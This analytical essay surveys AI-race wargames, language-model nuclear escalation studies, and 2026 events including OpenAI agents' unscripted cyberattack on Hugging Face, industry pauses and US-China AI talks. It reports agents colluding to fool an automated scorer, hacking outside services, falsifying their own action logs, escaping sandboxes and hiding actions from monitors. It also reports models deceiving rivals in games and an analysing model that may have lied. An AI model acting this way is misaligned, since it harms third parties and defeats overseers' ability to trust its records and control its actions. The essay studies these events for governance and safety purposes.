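Intelligence Rising grew out of an unstructured exercise that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew lessons from 30 early games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. These games took almost 200 hours in all, about four and a half hours each.

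Two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of. It also divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries depend on which others. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' choices at once, using a running score of each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. No team sees its rivals' choices before then. With only two actions per turn, teams have to prioritize. A government that uses one action to protect its laboratories and the other to impose an export ban cannot propose a treaty that turn.

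TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator decided how dangerous the ban was, so the game would have gone differently under a moderator who expected China to respond by building its own chips.

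Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that AI races destabilised the simulated world, that companies' and governments' interests were hard to align, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development. They also report that cybersecurity was crucial and that international agreements repeatedly emerged and then came under strain.

The game puts players in conditions that resemble a race, so it can't show how likely a race is. One of its two stated purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks, which it would do badly if nothing went wrong. The recurring agreements are more informative, because players kept looking for deals even though they had rivals to beat. These agreements suggest that keeping a deal may be harder than reaching one.

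The evidence comes from structured questioning of the game's three senior facilitators about patterns they had noticed, so it is poorly suited to counting how often deals held or games ended in disaster. The facilitators probably remember treaties that collapsed more easily than ones that lasted.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project runs an exercise in which one person plays the AI and others play the American government, China, Europe, the leading AI companies and the AI safety community. The AI player draws its goals from a set that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. A game can therefore end with AI in control even though no government wanted that.

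A participant described two games that differed mainly in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, which resembled Plan A, American leaders were more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected real leaders to be. They led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's leaders were similarly worried and competent, and they considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as people expect in real life, and the AIs won easily. China had much less leverage than the United States.

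If that result is right, a worried government in Washington could do far more to bring about a pause than one in Beijing. But there were only two games, and drawing the AI's goals at random added a lot of luck. If the AI drew misaligned goals half the time, two games would get different draws half the time, whatever the human players did. The first game also assumed a cooperative president, as AI 2040 does, so it isn't evidence that a president would cooperate.

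The same caution applies to the exercises in which Abecassis saw sabotage slow AI projects but never halt them. The strength of this evidence depends on who decided how much damage the sabotage did. If a facilitator rules that a cyberattack delays a project by three months, players will simply learn the facilitator's existing belief that sabotage causes short delays.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's exercises are shorter, and all the players are on one side. They act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and presents a crisis that threatens American security or the economy and marks a step towards transformative AI. The players work out what the crisis means, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend how the president should respond.

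RAND's Girven says the team ran 52 of these exercises in one year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

Each of these games stops when the committee makes its recommendation, so none can end in a race, a treaty or a takeover. No Chinese player can turn down an American offer or retaliate against an attack. The games therefore can't show whether a deal would hold or whether a threat would deter anyone.

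Crisis games can expose gaps in preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of the same crisis, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) uses the same format for a different one. If four groups of officials all asked for a way to shut down an AI system across several countries, and no agency had one, that would be worth knowing even if the scripted crisis were unlikely. Repeating a scenario also helps analysts distinguish what the crisis requires from what one forceful player wanted, although groups may also agree because they all work from the same script and prepared options.

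Two hours is very little time for a decision this important, but it may be realistic if Davidson is right that an intelligence explosion late in a pause could take less than a day.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play far more games than people can, and they write down their reasoning as they play. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, put them in charge of invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models in that experiment escalated, often suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases led to nuclear war.

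In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) made the crises longer and let the players deceive each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models did not see. The scenario set a deadline in 12 games and no deadline in 9.

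| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins over rivals, no deadline | Wins over rivals, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident because the simulation sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more violent one.

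Threats rarely deterred opponents. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, which included both threats and strikes, and after 18% of the moves at least as severe as tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Models de-escalated only by using less force.

### How much of this comes from the rules

The scoring explains much of this. On each turn, territory shifts towards the side that chose the more violent action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions' scores, and a side that gains enough territory wins. For example, a major conventional operation has a hidden score of 80 and nuclear posturing has 175, so a side that chooses nuclear posturing gains territory from one that chooses the conventional operation. If the losing side had made a concession instead, it would have lost even more.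 A real leader who backs down may get something in return or avoid a war, but a player in this game mainly gets closer to defeat.

The 25% figure also has no obvious baseline. Nuclear threats would look fairly effective if opponents de-escalated after only 10% of conventional moves, but counterproductive if they did so after 40%. And a count of what happens after threats leaves out the attacks that a player never attempted for fear of the response.

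The prompts also supplied some of the reasoning. In certain scenarios, they included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Payne found the models talking about closing windows of opportunity in every game of this type and took this as support for theories about rising and declining powers, but the models may have been repeating their instructions. Still, the instructions did not determine everything, since three models with the same briefings played very differently.

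GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline but lost every game without one, where it was so restrained that its rivals learned to ignore it. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all six wins would fall in the deadline games is about 3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing its opponent's habit of not following through. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast restraint. A state that is losing a race to AGI may also believe it is about to lose its last chance, so its past caution would be a poor guide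 to what it does next. The experiment gives a plausible account of how leaders might wrongly rely on a rival's past caution, but it can't show how often they would.

Accidents made it even harder for players to judge their rivals' intentions. Each nuclear move had a 5 to 15% chance of escalating further than the player intended, and only that player knew when this had happened. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. Some models tried to exploit their accidents instead of explaining them, reasoning that the other side would now think them more reckless than they were. Under MAIM, a hidden cyberattack could create the same confusion if it was meant to be limited but did more damage than the attacker intended.

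Playing against a copy did not reliably lead to peace. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne concludes from the first game that believing each other's threats can speed up a conflict, but one game per model is weak evidence. The games also don't show whether similar AI systems would combine against people, because the copies had opposing orders and there was no third party.

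### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues tested models on single decisions instead of whole games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that made the situation sound more desperate, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight American and Chinese models each answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

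In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

Part of the gap between that result and the nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games comes from the number of decisions in each game. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of independent decisions, it would have a 47% chance of using them at least once in 31 decisions. His scoring and deadlines probably explain the rest of the gap, along with the tendency of one strike to make another more likely. A model can therefore look safe in a test of single answers but be dangerous over a long crisis.

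The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, gave the same answer in all five runs on 47% of the questions. Payne's games between any two rivals covered six different crises, so replaying the tournament might have given quite different results.

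The nuclear rate depended more on which country the models advised than on the alarming sentences. Averaged over all the models, it was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised it by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the difference between countries a bias. Some states do threaten early nuclear use, and a good adviser would know that. But two governments that consulted the same model during a crisis might get advice that reinforced what each already feared about the other.

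The arms control questions bear more directly on whether a slowdown could be agreed. GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, but the models could choose only between cooperating and not cooperating. When the team repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original questions had left out the kind of conditional agreement that Plan A depends on. Games for people can have the same fault if players must choose from a prepared list.

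### Where people and models differ

The fairest way to compare people and models is to give them the same crisis. Payne describes a 2024 experiment in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models a confrontation between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the scenario was framed and did not account for meaningful differences between opponents.

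Newer models seem better at the last of these. In Payne's games without deadlines, the models described one another's habits accurately and used them to predict moves. They remained very sensitive to wording and even to language. Jensen and colleagues mention an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Agreements recur in Intelligence Rising, which people play, while the models in Payne's games conceded nothing. This difference doesn't show that people are more willing than models to make deals, because the two games offer different choices. In Intelligence Rising, a team can propose any treaty it can think of, and both sides may gain from it. In Payne's simulation, one side's gain is always the other's loss. People might concede just as rarely under Payne's rules, and models might readily sign treaties in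 Intelligence Rising, but testing this would require swapping the players.

Payne suggests that the models may use nuclear weapons so freely because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers another explanation, that the taboo against nuclear weapons has lasted because no real crisis has put it under enough pressure. People in a tabletop exercise aren't afraid of dying either, so their restraint may be a poor guide to what real leaders would do. Leaders have more to lose than players do, but they can also be tired, angry or badly informed in ways that a four-hour game does not reproduce.

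These experiments barely test the idea of a balance of power among AI systems. Payne's games have only two sides, so weaker players can't form a coalition against the strongest, and he lists crises with several parties as future work. Neither his study nor the benchmark tests whether one AI system would report another's misconduct to people or help conceal it. A useful test would need at least three AI systems from different makers, human supervisors who see only part of what happens, and something valuable that the systems could divide among themselves if they all kept quiet.

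## What governments, companies and AI agents have done so far

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents together carried out a cyberattack that nobody had scripted. The attack led OpenAI to pause some of its training. Two months later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can exploit a particular software weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some of these agents found that they could leave messages for one another.

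Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including the one on 80,000 Hours, had said the agents were looking for an answer key.

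The agents organised themselves quickly. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents agreed on signals such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared equipment, but their cooperation sometimes turned into conflict.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. These agents often had little to lose. Recruiters sought out agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had already lost its chance of a passing score. The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI systems would accept a serious loss for one another.

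The agents ran at different times, so the difference between 1,200 and 700 doesn't mean that 500 refused to take part. Of the 533 that were active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly joined, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent judged that another's uploads were malicious and decided not to participate, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the report. In their main findings, the investigators don't mention any agent that alerted a person, though one may have tried.

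Drexler argued that collusion is harder when a single defector can ruin the plan. In this case, one agent's refusal did not stop several hundred others. A refusal probably makes little difference unless the defector also reaches someone who can intervene.

The incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had similar tasks and the same scorer to fool, so an agent that found a working trick could help the others without losing anything. Rival companies' systems would often lack that common interest.

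Training may also explain some of the cooperation. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence that training had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. Another developer's agents might lack these habits, or might have learned them from similar training.

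The incident is more directly relevant to plans that rely on logs. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to deceive the scorer, not people. But false records can also mislead people, so anyone relying on Plan A's public research logs would need some assurance that the AI systems doing the research had not altered them.

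The investigation also shows how hard it is to check AI systems without using other AI systems. The three investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught errors in its work, noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. Plan A proposes that other companies' systems do the monitoring. That would probably have been safer here, but OpenAI would have had to show a competitor's model some of its most sensitive records.

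### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

OpenAI voluntarily gave the investigators access, and they agreed on seven questions to investigate. These did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. METR took no payment for the work.

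A commenter in the LessWrong discussion called these terms extremely restrictive. He wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American air crash, and he wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree to it. METR has also asked for more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

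Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement with three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: evaluators embedded inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

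Such access can produce findings that a company would not have published by itself. METR's weeks inside Anthropic led it to question the company's judgement that its models were below an important threshold. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

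Anthropic and OpenAI each made a promise about its own conduct, so each can narrow or withdraw it. The evaluators' influence comes from what they can see and publish. If they find a serious problem, they can warn the company and perhaps the public, but the company still decides whether to stop.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but no one can enforce it in court. None of the three measures limits how fast a company may train new models, though a careful auditor might slow a company down by finding problems that take time to fix.

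### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause began after the Hugging Face attack. The company stopped some uses of its frontier models in research clusters, including runs where a model could execute code. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes the pause to early tests suggesting that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

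By late August, OpenAI had resumed smaller training runs but kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that the largest run restarted on 28 August. The company said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

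OpenAI had reasons to pause earlier. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June some of them gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The pause came about two months after the first signs of trouble, and only after the agents had harmed another company. Other slowdowns may also start late if they depend on companies noticing danger themselves.

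OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When a company changes its rules just as its models reach the old limits, it may have learned something, or it may be loosening a promise that has become inconvenient. Outsiders can at least compare the old and new versions.

Anthropic also stopped some work. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

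OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the live internet, and communicated with one another across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

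Those findings show that even a short pause can be useful. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough, and it announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. If that was the first public notice, a rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did might have waited three weeks too long. Companies pausing together would need to tell one another promptly when they restarted, and probably to let someone check.

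There was no joint pause in September. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both while OpenAI's frontier training was stopped. Anthropic and Google may have restricted some work privately, since a product launch doesn't show what a company is training at the time. The launches still gave them a chance to attract customers while OpenAI was repairing its systems.

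The two OpenAI pauses add up to about 25 days, which is about 14% of a six-month lead or about 27% of a three-month lead. A leading company could probably take a few pauses of this length without losing its lead. The OpenAI pauses are poor evidence that any company would stop alone for a year, which might erase its lead.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September as part of wider trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called his meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng very successful, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

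Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and their governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly the same. The American version refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese version says "AI". The White House promised the next exchange by November, and Beijing said it would be in November. Both versions commit the governments to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither quoted passage limits what a country may build or provides for inspections.

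On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could be a modest step towards a verified agreement, since negotiators would need a common way to judge how dangerous a model is. They would still need access to each other's models, which is much harder to give.

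It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate event. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline, but news accounts of their meeting do not describe a session of the new dialogue. The dialogue's organisers may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

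The main reported result from Shenzhen was an agreement between the leaders that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes this account to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes a more general line from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi says the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

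Bessent's description leaves the scope uncertain. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without approval would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. A written text would have to specify which decisions require human involvement, and each army would need a way to show that it was complying.

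The incident channel might prove useful sooner. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If such agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American cyberattack and respond as if it were one. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent that. But Washington can only report what it knows, and OpenAI collected the record of its agents' message board on 20 July, nine days after the main attack on Hugging Face began. For the channel to work, companies would need to notice such incidents quickly and report them to the government.

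Trump's public position leaves little room for a slowdown. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In the same speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Yet he said the same week that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

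These remarks are compatible if Trump wants each country to write its own rules. That would fit Kokotajlo's revised idea that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, but Plan A later needs a shared ceiling on AI capability, which would be the kind of international limit Trump rejected.

Some American politicians want to go much further than he does. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on 22 November that people might lose control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her proposal resembles MIRI's halt, but it would bind only the United States, one of the two countries that MIRI wants to lead the coalition.

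Xi has emphasised access to AI more than limits on it. He has encouraged countries to use open-source AI, proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, and called for international cooperation. Open-source AI would help to spread the technology among many countries, as Plan A recommends. But Plan A also calls for keeping model weights secret, and a government cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

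### Export controls

The US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Its interim rule increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was leading the AI talks with China at the time.

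Unlike the accord or the understanding on military AI, the rule has legal force. It limits China's access to compute but not how fast American companies can develop AI. Beijing may reasonably see it as part of the race and become more suspicious of American proposals to slow down. American officials might answer that a larger lead would give them more time for safety, as Plans B and C assume. But the extra time would help only if the government made companies spend it on safety, which the interim rule does not do.

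The limit on remote access may slow Chinese AI but also make it harder to monitor. A cloud company can see roughly how much compute a Chinese customer rents. If the customer moves its work to chips in China, the United States loses that information, and inspectors under a later agreement would need the Chinese government's help to find the chips.

American companies can still sell some chips to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200. Bessent said he expected no change in Nvidia export policy, and that China had ordered few H200s because it was developing competing chips of its own. The more China succeeds in developing these chips, the less American export controls will restrain it, and the more any agreement will depend on access to Chinese factories.

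### Attacks on data centres

Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres on 1 March, in what the Uptime Institute called the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones so customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, and a zone in Bahrain lost power. Several Emirati banks, a ride-hailing company and payment firms reported disruptions.

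By mid-September, Amazon had still been unable to restore its Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the UAE after the Iranian strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers' data was permanently lost.

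This supports one assumption behind MAIM, that a state can disable data centres without nuclear weapons. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, not air strikes. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) also explains that the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of one another. A backup that close protects against a fire or a power cut much better than against air strikes.

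Stopping a whole company would be harder. Amazon had at least 117 zones across 39 regions at the time, and the strikes affected three zones, or less than 3%. Amazon told customers to move their work elsewhere. An AI developer that kept copies of its model in several countries could also move its work, losing some chips but keeping the model.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment, and an American military contractor said that the more sensitive government data was in facilities inside the United States. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project and was already at war, so its decision is weak evidence of whether a government at peace would start a conflict to delay a rival's training run.

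The strikes also show the risk for countries that host foreign data centres. Iran attacked an American company, but the damage was in the Emirates and Bahrain, where it hurt local banks and businesses. A government asked to host data centres under Plan A would want to know how the deal would protect its people and businesses.

MAIM also works only if governments know what would provoke an attack. The official wording on the US–China dialogue mentions risks, benefits and incidents, but no training run, number of chips or degree of automation that would lead either side to act. The reported understanding on military AI sets some limit on how armies use AI, but none on how powerful a system anyone may build. Governments may have made clearer threats in private, and a sabotaged training run might look like an ordinary technical failure, so public silence is weak evidence that neither has happened.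 But a private warning can deter only those who hear about it, and the companies deciding how far to automate their research might not know what would provoke an attack.

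## How likely forecasters and experts judge these outcomes

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of his July 2026 interview. He compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, which has similar odds, about 17% with one bullet in six chambers.

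If Plan A avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, the chance of getting a deal and avoiding catastrophe is about 4 to 17% (5% × 0.85 to 20% × 0.85). The authors have not published this range. Besides disasters, the remaining 83 to 96% includes a race that turns out well, a lasting halt, and a plateau in the technology that makes a deal unnecessary.

### How the odds of a deal moved

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that several parts of the plan seem unlikely: a major deal with China, rules that make companies go much slower than they could, and total research transparency, which he thought was probably the least likely. Estimates for Plan A "or something like it" therefore depend on what counts as similar. A treaty that relied on confidential audits would probably be easier to get, so someone who counts it as Plan A should give a higher probability than someone who insists on public research logs.

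Kokotajlo changed his estimates within weeks of publication. In a Lawfare podcast episode recorded on 3 August, the host Kevin Frazier said that after the Hugging Face attack Kokotajlo had raised the probability of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of Plan D, the race under light rules, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures in his reply.

Plan D lost ten points, but Plan A gained only three. The combined probability of all other outcomes rose from 55% to 62%. These include Plans B, C and S, as well as options outside the five plans, such as slowing down alone and hoping that China does the same. The attack apparently made Kokotajlo think an unrestrained race was less likely without making him think Washington and Beijing were much closer to a deal.

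The news only slightly changed his forecast of the deal itself. A consistent forecaster multiplies the odds of an outcome by how many times more likely the news is if that outcome is coming than if it isn't. His odds of Plan A went from 15:85 to 18:82, a factor of about 1.2, while his odds against Plan D rose by a factor of 1.7. This difference seems reasonable, because an American company's accident gives Americans a reason to regulate but is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

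Kokotajlo also found it encouraging that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking that the government be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other governments. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition, and he took this as a rejection of Plan D.

These estimates predate the events of the autumn. Amodei's call for slower progress and the new incident channel make a deal look more likely, but Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" makes one look less likely.

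### Whether a deal would come in time

The chance of a useful deal also depends on when companies fully automate AI research. Kokotajlo's median forecast for that is the end of 2028, before the deal in AI 2040 begins. He worries that a company could get there while diplomats are still negotiating.

Suppose there were a 30% chance that governments would be willing to sign a deal in 2029, and a 50% chance that companies would already have automated their research by then, which would leave a deal worth little. If these were independent, the chance of a useful deal would be about 15%. They probably aren't, because faster progress would also frighten governments sooner.

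Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing AI 2027 and 2028 when the scenario came out. It was as late as 2030 towards the end of 2025, then returned to about 2028. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on AI 2040, has a median of 2030. Because his median leaves more time for negotiation, Larsen could agree with Kokotajlo on every political question and still think a timely deal is more likely.

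Frazier asked whether the dates should be pushed back again because of new research, summarised in Jack Clark's newsletter, which found that AI systems are still poor at thinking up original research. Kokotajlo replied that AI 2027 doesn't show AI systems with this ability until mid-2027, so its absence in mid-2026 means little. That is a fair answer about the scenario, but the weakness would be much stronger evidence against short timelines if it lasted until the end of 2027.

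### Checking the team's numbers against one another

Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn against people. He told 80,000 Hours that if the Plan A deal collapsed and the race resumed, the world would be no worse off than without it, and perhaps somewhat better off. One of his colleagues gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of collapsing or degrading significantly within ten years.

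These views are hard to reconcile with a 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A. If half of all deals collapsed, and half of those collapses ended in catastrophe, collapses alone would create a 25% chance of catastrophe. For the total to be 15%, at most 30% of collapses could end in catastrophe, even if deals that held were perfectly safe.

The discrepancy may arise because Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is sturdier than his colleague does, because many of the slowdowns that "degrade" still achieve most of their purpose, or because "total catastrophe" is a narrower outcome than AI systems turning on people. A reader who doesn't know which explanation is right can't tell what the 15% refers to.

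### Why game results are not forecasts

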